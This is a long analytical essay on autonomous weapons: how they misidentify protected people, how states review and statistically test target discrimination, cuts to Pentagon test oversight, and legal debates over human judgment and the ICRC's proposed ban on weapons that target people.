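One advantage of identical software is that an army that finds the flaw can correct every copy at once, whereas it would have to retrain soldiers one by one. According to Small Wars Journal, armies can spread updates through their units quickly, though a faulty update would spread just as fast. The total harm therefore depends on how soon somebody notices the error. The second Patriot shootdown came about ten days after the first, even though the first killed allies and led to an investigation. An error could take much longer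 to notice when the victims are strangers and the weapon sends back no video.

**Status that changes after launch** is almost unavoidable, because people are wounded, surrender or move while a drone is on its way. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that once jamming cuts off a drone from its operator, only what people put into it before launch can affect the attack. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone's stored pictures could help it navigate but could not show who would be at the petrol station when it arrived.

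When people are the targets, each such error usually kills one person or a few, so this failure ranks below shared errors. The error is much worse when the target is a building that has filled with civilians since the launch.

**Deception by the enemy** is almost certain. Camouflage and decoys are lawful, and armies have always used them against human observers. An enemy may also be able to learn exactly what an autonomous weapon looks for by reading its software, which isn't possible with a human pilot's judgment. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that some of the Russian drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and that their recognition code was readable.

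Most deception makes a weapon miss real targets or attack false ones, which harms the attacker more than it harms civilians. Civilians are in danger when the false target is close to them. Deception can also harm them indirectly if an army that keeps missing camouflaged vehicles broadens the target profile until it also matches farm trailers.

**Fighters imitating protected people** would exploit the weapon's restraint. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be protected, for instance by feigning surrender, but some fighters will do it anyway. The more reliably a drone spares people with raised hands, the more reason fighters have to fake surrender.

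If a false surrender fools the weapon, a fighter escapes and may kill someone later. An army can accept that risk more easily with a drone than with a patrol, because no soldier is standing in front of the man with his hands up. The greater danger to protected people is that, after enough false surrenders, commanders may remove the exception for surrender from the software. The weapon would then attack people who surrender in earnest.

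## How could the ability to discriminate be tested before a weapon is fielded?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to review every new weapon they develop, buy or adopt. This weapons review must determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Article 36 does not specify how to determine this or set a standard of accuracy. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, reviews new weapons under its own policy.

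An autonomous weapon finds its own targets, so the lawyers who review one need tests that show how often it will pick the wrong ones. A review of a rifle can be brief because a rifle hits roughly what the soldier aims at. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using a weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful. They think states still have to decide, among other things, how a review should assess unpredictability.

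### The American rules and the people who apply them

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains some of the most detailed testing rules that any state has published. It requires verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the system suits its intended use. Developers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it, and look for unanticipated behaviour. Most autonomous weapons that could kill people need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials.

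It is unclear how much this senior review has mattered. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary of defence may waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

The directive may soon change. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public as of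 early December.

In a letter to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would limit the risks if the revision compressed testing to get weapons into service faster. But Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. That gives us good reason to expect tests of whether a weapon hits tanks, because troops soon notice one that misses. We have less reason to expect careful tests of false positives, because an army may never learn that a man its drone killed was a civilian.

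The Pentagon also has fewer people to oversee such tests. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work in combat conditions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office in May 2025, saying they would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cuts reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A GAO breakdown shows the number had risen to 45 by January 2026.

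The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults. The office may also miss weapons developed through the Pentagon's fast route for new technology. Only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route were on the office's list in February 2026, according to an August letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross published (U.S. Senate, 2026).

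Outsiders now find it harder to follow this work. The office removed its public annual reports from its website (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026) and missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

A separate Pentagon division that supports the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), which summarizes another GAO report. The Pentagon counted how many planned tasks it had finished but had no measure of whether those tasks made its AI more trustworthy. Officials told the auditors that AI weapons projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines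 (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

A Senate committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the directive's review into law and set testing criteria (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would make the test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A House version of the bill is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

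### Choosing the conditions and the cases

No state appears to have published a full protocol for testing whether a weapon can tell lawful targets from protected people. Suppose an army wants to field a small drone that finds and attacks enemy infantry by itself. Its testers would first have to write down the conditions in which commanders may use it, for instance over open farmland in daylight, from a height of 50 to 150 metres and for at most 20 minutes after launch. The test results would apply only to those conditions.

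The testers would then list the people whom the drone might meet there and must not attack.

| Person | Why the software might attack |
|---|---|
| Farmer with a hoe or spade | The tool resembles a rifle |
| Child with a toy gun | The toy resembles a weapon |
| Civilian guard outside a shop | The weapon is real |
| Civil defence worker digging | He wears a uniform and appears to be preparing a position |
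| Army medic | He wears an enemy uniform and may carry a pistol |
| Surrendering soldier | He wears an enemy uniform and his rifle is close by |
| Wounded soldier who can no longer fight | He may still be moving or touching a weapon |
| Unconscious soldier | He looks like a soldier lying in cover |
| Prisoner under escort | He wears a uniform and walks with armed men |
| Journalist | The helmet and body armour look military |
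| Villagers carrying a casualty | They move in a group with a heavy load |
| Civilian sheltering in a ditch | The posture and position are those of infantry |

They would also need ordinary enemy soldiers who are lawful targets, because a drone that never fired would pass every test in the table.

Many of the cases should come in pairs that differ in only one fact. The testers could film a soldier holding a rifle in a trench, then film him in the same place and light with the rifle on the ground and his hands up. If the software attacks both times, it is not responding to the surrender. The testers could also erase the soldier from the picture. If the software still reports a soldier, it has learned to recognise the trench, much as Shaya's network learned to recognise the ground around vehicles.

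Some pairs of scenes will look identical on video, such as a man burying a bomb and a man burying a water pipe. The drone should hold fire in both cases, so the testers should not give it credit for attacking the bomber.

### Agreeing on the right answers

Each test case needs a factual record and a legal label. In a staged case, the director knows whether an actor is playing a farmer or a fighter, but with real footage, somebody has to investigate to establish the facts. Lawyers can then decide whether the law would allow an attack given those facts. Several lawyers from countries with different doctrines should label each case separately, because experts disagree about the legal tests themselves.

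The testers should then measure how often the lawyers agree, but a simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose two lawyers each label 1,000 cases, and each calls 100 people targets and 900 protected. They agree on 940 cases, or 94%. However, two people who labelled cases at random in those proportions would already agree on 82%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

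kappa = (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the lawyers agreed on only 70 of the 130 people whom at least one of them called a target. If there were more than two lawyers, the testers could use a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa.

Testers can report the disputed cases separately without settling these disagreements, and the state can decide in advance that its weapon must spare anyone whom, say, two of nine lawyers consider protected. That would be a policy choice, because the legal presumption of civilian status deals with doubt about the facts, and here the lawyers know the facts but disagree about the law.

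Wrong labels would also limit how low an error rate the test could confirm. If 1% of 3,000 people labelled "protected" were really fighters, a perfect weapon would attack those 30 and seem to have a 1% error rate. Testers would have to investigate every apparent mistake. They should also recheck a random sample of apparent successes, because correcting only the labels that count against the weapon would make it look better than it is.

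### Scoring each situation separately

An overall false-positive rate can hide a disastrous result in one situation. Consider a drone with these invented results:

| Protected people | Trials | Wrongly attacked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians with nothing in their hands | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Farmers with tools | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Surrendering soldiers | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 67 | 0.67% |

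A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the drone spares more than 99% of protected people, even though it attacks two in five of those who surrender. The overall figure depends mostly on how many easy cases the testers included.

Testers should also count a whole encounter as one trial, from the moment the drone could first detect a person until it attacks or leaves. An error rate per picture is a poor measure of the danger to that person, because the software may classify him many times. If it examines a man ten times a second for a minute, it makes 600 classifications. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly triggering an attack, the chance of at least one wrong trigger would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. The true figure would be lower because errors on successive pictures are not independent, and a weapon can reduce it further by requiring several matches in a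 row.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a drone wrongly attacks a fraction p of the farmers it meets. The probability that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the testers could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. A drone that spares farmers may not spare medics, so each of the twelve situations in the list needs its own 3,000 trials, or 36,000 in all.

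A single mistake would spoil the result, and the testers would then need more trials to support the same claim.

| Mistakes in one situation | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total for twelve situations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 36,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 57,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 76,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 93,000 |

Requiring zero mistakes would usually reject even a very good weapon. A drone with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 in every situation, ten times better than required, would make 3.6 mistakes on average in 36,000 trials and have only about a 3% chance of making none. If the testers planned 6,300 trials per situation and allowed up to two mistakes in each, its chance of passing would rise to about 73%. They would have to fix both numbers beforehand, because a developer who could keep adding trials until the results looked good could eventually pass by chance.

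An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an example, and no state appears to have published a limit. Whether that rate is low enough depends partly on how many protected people the weapons will encounter. If a fleet of drones encountered 200,000 farmers in a season, it would mean about 200 wrongful attacks. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error in each situation.

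Showing that a weapon is bad takes far fewer trials than showing that it is good. If a drone attacks 10% of surrendering soldiers, it has only about a 4% chance of getting through 30 surrender trials without a mistake. An army could therefore eliminate the worst designs in a few days, and any army that fields a weapon without running even 30 such trials has chosen not to check for this failure.

### Repeated footage and staged actors

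The formula 3/n works only if the trials are independent, meaning that one trial's result does not help predict another's. Ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second contain 250 frames, but they all show the same man with the same hoe. If the software classifies the first frame correctly, it will probably classify the rest correctly too.

Suppose the testers cut 3,000 short clips from 30 long recordings, 100 from each. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a collection is worth by dividing the number of clips by

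1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of clips from each recording and r measures how closely results within a recording resemble one another. If r is 0, the clips are independent. If r is 1, all the clips from a recording give the same result, so there are really only 30 trials. With r at 0.5, the 3,000 clips are worth about 59 independent trials. A clean result would then show only that the error rate is below about 5%, instead of the 0.1% that the testers might have announced. A clean test also gives no way to estimate r, because there are no mistakes to compare. The testers would need an estimate from earlier tests or would have to assume the worst.

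Staged scenes have a similar problem. If 20 actors each surrender 150 times, the drone is tested on 3,000 surrenders but only 20 people, probably in the same field and wearing borrowed uniforms. They will have had the same instructions for raising their hands. Real soldiers may surrender with a broken arm, crawl out of a collapsed trench or wave a dirty shirt. Actors also know that the drone is harmless, so they will not freeze, run or drop to the ground as terrified people do.

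A test is more informative if it varies the people, places, clothes, light and gestures than if it repeats the same ones. Three hundred surrenders staged by 300 people in 300 places would be better evidence than 3,000 staged by the same 20 actors. But even the more varied test would include only situations the testers thought of. They cannot draw a random sample from a future war, so the formula gives a limit only for encounters like those in the test.

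### What each method can show

No single method provides enough varied, realistic cases with known answers, so an army would have to combine several.

| Method | What testers can learn | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded footage | Error rates on many real scenes | What happens when the drone changes its own view by moving |
| Simulation | Which rare or dangerous scenes cause failures | The error rate outside the simulator |
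| Field exercises | Whether the complete weapon works in wind, dust and jamming | Very low error rates, or reactions to real danger |
| Adversarial testing | How an enemy could fool the weapon | How often an enemy will |
| Silent running | What the weapon would attack in a real war | Whether the people operating beside it were right |
| Monitoring after fielding | What the weapon does in use | Anything before it can harm people |

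Recorded footage is the cheapest way to run thousands of trials, and testers can reuse it to compare weapons. They must keep it secret from the developers, because software can do very well on pictures it was trained on. Most footage, unlike the Uruzgan recordings, has no reliable record of who the people in it were, and testers have at best the crew's opinion.

In a simulator, testers can make a child run in front of the drone 10,000 times without endangering anyone. They can also change one detail at a time to find the point at which the software fails. But if the software responds differently to computer-drawn skin, cloth and shadows, 10,000 trials without a mistake are weak evidence of how it will treat real children. To check this, testers could film several hundred scenes, rebuild them in the simulator, and run the software on both versions. If the scenes it gets wrong on film differ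 from those it gets wrong in the simulator, they should use the simulator to look for failures but not to estimate how common they are.

Field exercises include what the other two methods leave out, such as a vibrating camera, a dirty lens and a weak battery, but they are slow. A team staging 40 encounters a day would need 75 days for 3,000 trials of one situation and 900 days for all twelve situations. Exercises can still reveal large faults, but someone has to act on them. The Patriot's system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises before it failed in Iraq.

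For adversarial testing, an army would have a separate team try to defeat the weapon. The team should try to hide real targets and to make the drone attack a bus or a medic, since an enemy might want to provoke an atrocity and film it. It should have a copy of the software, because an enemy may recover an unexploded drone and read its code. Because the team looks for the worst cases, its success rate should not be read as the weapon's error rate. If the team finds nothing, the result means little unless the army also reports how long the team tried and how much access it had.

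In silent running, the army installs the software on drones that people control, without connecting it to the weapons, and records what the software would have attacked. This tests it on real people, in real weather, and with the real proportion of fighters to civilians. If the software would have attacked a man whom the crew spared, investigators can watch him for longer or ask local people who he is. But when the crew and the software agree, both may be wrong. The Uruzgan crew mistook a convoy for Taliban, and software that made the same mistake would probably have scored as an excellent match.

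To deal with this, investigators would have to check a random sample of the cases in which the crew and the software agreed. The sample would also give armed forces an estimate of how often their own people misidentify civilians, which they now lack. But silent running produces few examples of rare situations. If one in 2,000 people the drones observe is surrendering, the army would have to observe six million people to collect 3,000 surrenders. The crews also fly where they expect to find fighters, while an autonomous drone might search elsewhere.

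Monitoring after fielding can reveal errors that every earlier test missed, but only after the weapon has harmed its first victims. It also requires records, and a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys the records it carries. The Senate bill would require autonomous weapons to keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. An army that relied on reports alone would underestimate the harm, because many mistaken attacks on civilians would go unnoticed. It could instead investigate a random sample of strikes. If it checked 300 and found that none had hit a protected person by mistake, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the weapon's strikes made that mistake. That percentage depends on how many of the people the weapon encounters are protected, so it could rise if the fighting moved.

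### After a software update

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. The 2023 directive requires further checks when changes are made after operational testing, including a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether the change has damaged critical safety features. The Department of Defense also requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures make a weapon substantially different from the one it approved.

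Such checks are easier for conventional programs, in which an engineer can often tell which functions a change affects. Retraining a neural network usually changes many of its internal values at once. Adding pictures of camouflaged tanks to the training data might make the software worse at recognising ambulances. Liezenga and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they gave a detector extra training on drone footage.

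An army that changes its software each week could not repeat 36,000 trials for every update. It could instead rerun the stored recordings automatically and compare the new version's decisions with the old one's. Human testers could then focus on the cases where the two versions disagree and restage them in the field. Matching decisions on every recording would be reassuring only about the situations recorded.

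Developers who reuse the same recordings will also start to fit the software to them, even without training on them, because they keep the versions that pass and discard the others. A version with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing, by luck, a test that requires 3,000 trials without an error. If developers submit ten such versions, each tested on a fresh set of trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Testers should therefore record every attempt and set aside some cases to use only once.

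Retesting can delay updates that an army urgently needs in wartime. An enemy may change its camouflage within days, and the old version of the software may be dangerous to civilians. If an army discovers such a flaw, it can switch off the affected mode or have a person choose targets while it tests the correction. Testers could handle urgent updates faster if developers kept the navigation software separate from the target-selection software, because an update that helps the weapon fly through jamming would then leave target selection unchanged. Testers would still have to confirm that the new flight path did not give the camera an unfamiliar view.

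A weapon may need retesting when an army moves it from farmland to a town, or when summer turns to winter, even if its software hasn't changed, because the earlier tests were done under different conditions.

### Can any test cover a battlefield?

Critics can object that a battlefield is too varied for any such test. Each of the twelve situations above could occur in, say, four kinds of terrain, in five kinds of weather or light, and at four distances. That makes 960 combinations, which would need almost 2.9 million clean trials. Testers could run fewer if good results in one combination predicted good results in the next, but Shaya's experiments with radar images show how badly recognition can fail in a new scene. The list of situations may also be incomplete. Testers preparing a weapon for Kunar might have included farmers with tools but not bareheaded girls with sickles on a ridge.

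Testers can partly measure how incomplete their list is, using a method developed by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They would sort the encounters from silent running into kinds of situation and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of encounters gives an estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. If 20 kinds occurred only once among 10,000 encounters, the chance would be about 0.2%. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, but an enemy will try to change them. It also depends on how finely the testers divide the situations, and it does not identify the situations missing from the list.

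Defenders of testing can reply that the weapon does not need to work on every battlefield, because an army can restrict it to the conditions in which it passed. The ICRC wants strict limits so that commanders can judge every possible strike in advance, and those limits would also leave fewer cases to test. If the drone may fly only over one kind of terrain, in clear daylight and at one distance, the 960 combinations shrink back to twelve.

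This reply is strong for weapons that attack military equipment in places without civilians. For a radar-seeking weapon, testers could list the radars known to operate in an area, record each one's signals many times, and check that the weapon ignores all the civilian and neutral ones. They could also test whether the weapon shuts down when it reaches the edge of the area or its time limit. The commander would still have to know that no unlisted radar had arrived.

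Narrow conditions help less when the targets are people. If an army could be sure that no civilians were left in the drone's area, it could drop seven of the twelve situations, including the farmer and the child. It would still need 15,000 clean trials for the other five, because medics, prisoners, and soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious can be wherever soldiers are fighting. Real surrenders and wounds are also among the hardest cases to stage.

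## Should machines select people as targets, and under what limits?

If a drone passed all these tests and made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, some roboticists and lawyers would want armies to use it. The ICRC would still want to forbid its use against people. Other lawyers think both sides focus too much on the weapon. In their view, IHL mainly regulates attacks, so one commander may lawfully use a weapon that another uses unlawfully.

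### Could machines do better than soldiers?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could eventually select people as targets. He calls soldiers' record of obeying IHL "dismal" and argues that if autonomous weapons saved innocent lives, using them could become a moral duty. Trabucco and Heller summarise his six reasons, each of which has a weakness.

| Arkin's reason | Weakness |
|---|---|
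| A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can gather more information before firing | A remote-controlled drone gives its operator the same freedom |
| Its sensors will be far better than human eyes | Soldiers can use the same sensors |
| It feels no fear, hatred, hunger or exhaustion | It feels no pity either |
| It does not disregard evidence that contradicts its expectations | Software can pick up expectations from its training data |
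| It combines information from more sources, and faster | None of the sources may contain the fact that matters |
| It can report war crimes by the soldiers it works with | Somebody has to keep the records and act on them |

A drone's lack of fear is probably its most important advantage. A soldier who waits to be sure someone is hostile may die, whereas an army that loses a drone loses only money. But a drone often protects people, who may die if it waits too long. The soldiers in Kunar who fired on the girls cutting grass believed the group was about to attack their post. If a drone had been guarding that post, the commander would have had to decide in advance how long it should wait when an attack seemed to be coming. A commander worried about the soldiers might not have let it wait long.

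Trabucco and Heller also expect that a machine would not classify a vehicle as military merely because it was in a combat area. But trained software can rely on a vehicle's surroundings in much the same way. In Shaya's experiments with radar images, a network often identified the correct vehicle from the surrounding ground alone.

Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any shot its coded rules do not permit. Maya Brehm, writing for the campaign group Article 36 in 2019, dismisses this as an imaginary fix that treats interpreting the law as a calculation. That seems too harsh for simple prohibitions. A computer could apply a rule such as "never fire within 300 metres of this hospital" more consistently than a tired crew. However, the governor can only check the description it gets from the recognition software. If that software had labelled the girls' sickles as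 rifles, the governor might have applied its rule on armed enemies correctly and still let the weapon fire.

Trabucco and Heller accept that nobody yet knows whether soldiers or machines would do better. They propose to find out by dividing each legal rule into mental tasks, then measuring how well soldiers and machines perform each task and how much each could improve. They try this on two cases. In the first, an attacker sees a parked civilian truck in an area where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, the attacker must recognise that:

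1. it is a vehicle and not, for example, a gun emplacement;
2. it is a truck and not a tank;
3. it is civilian and not military;
4. it is carrying supplies for civilian building work and not ammunition.

In the other case, based on Kunar, the attacker must recognise that the people on the ridge are wearing ordinary clothes without any distinctive sign, cutting grass rather than building a fighting position, and holding sickles rather than rifles.

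Trabucco and Heller think machines might eventually do better in both cases, because stress, heat and divided attention make soldiers misperceive things. This is plausible for tasks that depend on appearance, such as telling a truck from a tank. As evidence of progress, they cite a commercial scanner that identifies weapons on people walking through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy, although identifying weapons on a distant ridge is much harder. But the last task in the truck case also depends on facts that an image doesn't show, since sacks of cement look the same whether they are for a school or a bunker. A full comparison would probably find machines better at some tasks and people better at others.

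### Which soldier should the machine have to beat?

The answer also depends on the choice of soldier. Suppose that careful tests produced these invented results:

| Who selects the target | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 protected people encountered |
|---|---|
| Average soldier on patrol | 10 |
| Well-trained soldier with strict orders | 4 |
| Soldier at a safe distance, using the drone's camera and software | 2 |
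| Autonomous drone | 5 |

The drone's manufacturer could correctly say that the drone makes half as many mistakes as a soldier, while a critic could correctly say that it makes more than twice as many as a soldier with the same equipment.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I helps decide between these comparisons, because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. Trabucco and Heller conclude that a state with autonomous weapons would have to use them wherever they were more likely to spare civilians. By the same reasoning, it would have to use a soldier with the drone's camera wherever that was feasible and safer still. The machine should therefore have to beat the best alternative the army has for the attack, and beating an average soldier is enough only if the army has nothing better.

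When jamming has cut the radio link, nobody can operate the drone remotely, and the alternatives may be to shell the area, send in infantry or call off the attack. An autonomous drone could well be more discriminating than artillery. This is the best practical argument for such weapons, stronger than the general claim that machines will be better than people. It also requires evidence about how well soldiers judge targets with technical aids, since the Uruzgan crew had a good camera and plenty of time and still misjudged who the targets were.

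A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths, because cheap weapons may lead to more attacks. If soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and 2% hit the wrong people, that is 20 wrongful attacks, whereas drones that carry out 5,000 attacks with a 1% error rate would make 50. Trabucco and Heller argue that banning weapons that comply better than soldiers would mean preferring more deaths to fewer merely because humans did the killing, but that follows only if the number of attacks stays about the same.

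### Is the weapon at fault, or its user?

In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) replied in *Out of the Loop* that a ban was "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They accept that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, but argue that others would be unlawful only if somebody used them in a way that broke existing rules, as a soldier can with a rifle. They add that a general ban might deprive armies of weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

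Schmitt and Thurnher also gave practical reasons. Remote control needs many people, at least 55 for a single Predator drone by one estimate they cite. It also fails when the enemy jams the link, and it may be too slow against an enemy whose weapons act without human input. The war in Ukraine has shown that they were right about jamming. Their argument that a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "left the drawing board" is now out of date.

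Wood makes a similar case in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. An anti-tank weapon that might hit construction vehicles may still be the most discriminating weapon available against tanks that an army urgently needs to stop. Wood argues that the law judges attackers only by the information reasonably available to them. This argument rests on the "Rendulic rule", from a trial of German generals after the Second World War.

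The rule fits a pilot better than it fits the user of an autonomous weapon. A pilot who sees raised hands must act on that new information. If a drone's camera records raised hands an hour after launch, the user may not know, and software cannot have knowledge in the legal sense. The user could still be held responsible, because a court could ask whether they should have launched a drone that would not respond to surrender. But that question is about the choice of weapon, which makes Wood's distinction between a bad weapon and a bad use of one less clear.

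States have sometimes banned a weapon even though careful soldiers could use it lawfully. Many states banned anti-personnel mines, for example, because armies so often failed to fence and mark minefields and keep civilians out. The ICRC cites the mine ban, the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It adds that bans prevent more suffering if states agree on them before the weapons are widely used.

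Trabucco and Heller are sceptical of the comparison with mines because they think nearly every state that has made, traded or used anti-personnel mines has stayed outside the ban. That is an exaggeration, since Britain, France and Italy all made such mines before joining. But the United States and Russia have stayed outside, and both are developing autonomous weapons.

### Does the law already require human judgment?

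Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law does not require human judgment in targeting. Article 57 prescribes an analysis that someone or something must complete before an attack, and Jensen expects that machines may one day do this as well as people, or better. Jensen thinks states disagree too widely for anyone to claim that they have accepted a rule requiring human judgment. Jensen also quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who considers the law's focus on humans a product of history that could change.

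The ICRC answers that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that these can only be people. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can apply the law only through human decisions. This is a good argument that people are responsible for an attack, but a weaker one that they must do the analysis themselves. A commander could accept full responsibility and still rely on a machine, just as commanders rely on radar to locate aircraft. The wording of Article 57 does not clearly settle how far that reliance may go, and lawyers also dispute when target verification must be complete.

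States have moved somewhat towards the ICRC's position. In 2019 the UN's expert group on these weapons affirmed that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that their use complies with IHL. Its 2026 report, also adopted by consensus, requires human judgment and control. Neither document is binding, and a general requirement of human judgment does not mean that a person must judge each target, since the report deals with weapons that select targets without an operator's intervention. Jensen is therefore still right that no treaty clearly requires such a judgment, but it is harder to argue that states see no necessary role for humans.

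The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti raise an objection that would apply even to a machine that never misidentified anyone. They compare attackers with public officials, who must consider the case in front of them and may not bind themselves in advance. If an official decided in January to reject every application from a certain street, an applicant in June could fairly complain that nobody had considered her application, even if it deserved rejection. A weapon's software similarly fixes the decision to kill before the person comes into view.

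Writing for Article 36, Brehm takes up this idea and describes "a duty to constantly exercise discretion". Even when someone fits the description of a lawful target, a soldier can choose not to shoot. A soldier who finds a terrified young conscript hiding in a ditch might let him live, although the conscript has not surrendered and the law would permit an attack. An autonomous weapon could do this only if somebody had anticipated the situation.

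Armies have long killed people lawfully without considering them individually. Gunners shelling a trench, for example, do not see the conscripts in it. If the law required attackers to exercise discretion about every individual target, much ordinary artillery fire would be unlawful. But if discretion about the attack as a whole were enough, a commander could claim to have met the requirement by studying a trench before sending an autonomous drone to it.

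The artillery commander still decides much more about what will happen than the user of a weapon that searches a whole district for six hours. The commander chooses a particular place shortly before the shells land and can stop the next salvo. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is therefore a good reason to limit how far from the user's decision, in time and distance, a weapon may strike, even if it does not show that all autonomous weapons are unlawful.

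### What would the Red Cross ban?

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon altogether: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow the rest under several restrictions:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature.
- The treaty would limit how long, over how large an area and on what scale they could operate.
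- Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects were present.
- A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Where necessary, they would have to destroy or disable themselves.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the exact wording of the ban on targeting people. The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states are discussing autonomous weapons. The ban would cover any weapon designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people in some other way. A weapon could still use a camera to detect people and hold its fire, because their presence would then prevent the strike rather than trigger it.

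The ICRC's main reason is that a target's legal status should be unlikely to change between activation and strike. A tank will probably still be a military objective in an hour, but a soldier can surrender in seconds. The working paper adds that criminals and terrorists might obtain anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and that police forces might use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

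One serious argument against a ban is that, on a front line that civilians have left, it might lead an army to shell a trench instead of sending drones that could recognise at least some surrenders. The ICRC's concern about swarms striking until nobody is left alive applies less to a single drone with a reliable surrender detector. But no public test has shown that such a detector exists. An army also cannot guarantee that a weapon it builds for a front line without civilians will stay there.

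Trabucco and Heller oppose a ban but suggest a similar limit for situations that machines cannot handle. They would let a weapon select only targets that are "without question, targetable", a solution they take from the law professor Marco Sassòli. They say this would essentially guarantee compliance with the rule of distinction. That is too optimistic, because software can mistake something else for such a target. They still disagree with the ICRC, mainly about whether any group of people could ever meet that standard.

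#### A tank with its crew inside

Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank and kill everyone in it, but could not attack a soldier walking beside it. This distinction is easier to defend as a way to prevent mistakes, because civilians rarely drive tanks, than as a rule that machines should not kill people. Brehm points out that weapons aimed at objects also kill the people inside or nearby, and concludes that a ban on targeting people would not be enough.

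Classifying a tank as "military by nature" does not settle whether a weapon may attack it. The tank may be a wreck, or its crew may be surrendering beside it. The ICRC also counts armoured personnel carriers as military by nature, but armies use some of the same vehicles as ambulances, which the law protects. A weapon that recognised only the shape of the hull could attack an ambulance. The other restrictions, especially supervision, would have to deal with such cases.

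#### A truck that the army has borrowed

If an army requisitions a bakery's delivery truck to take soldiers to the front, the truck is a military objective while it is used this way, but the ICRC would still bar autonomous weapons from attacking it. A drone operator who had watched the soldiers climb in could order a strike. The limit therefore reserves the decision to attack for someone who may know what the truck is being used for.

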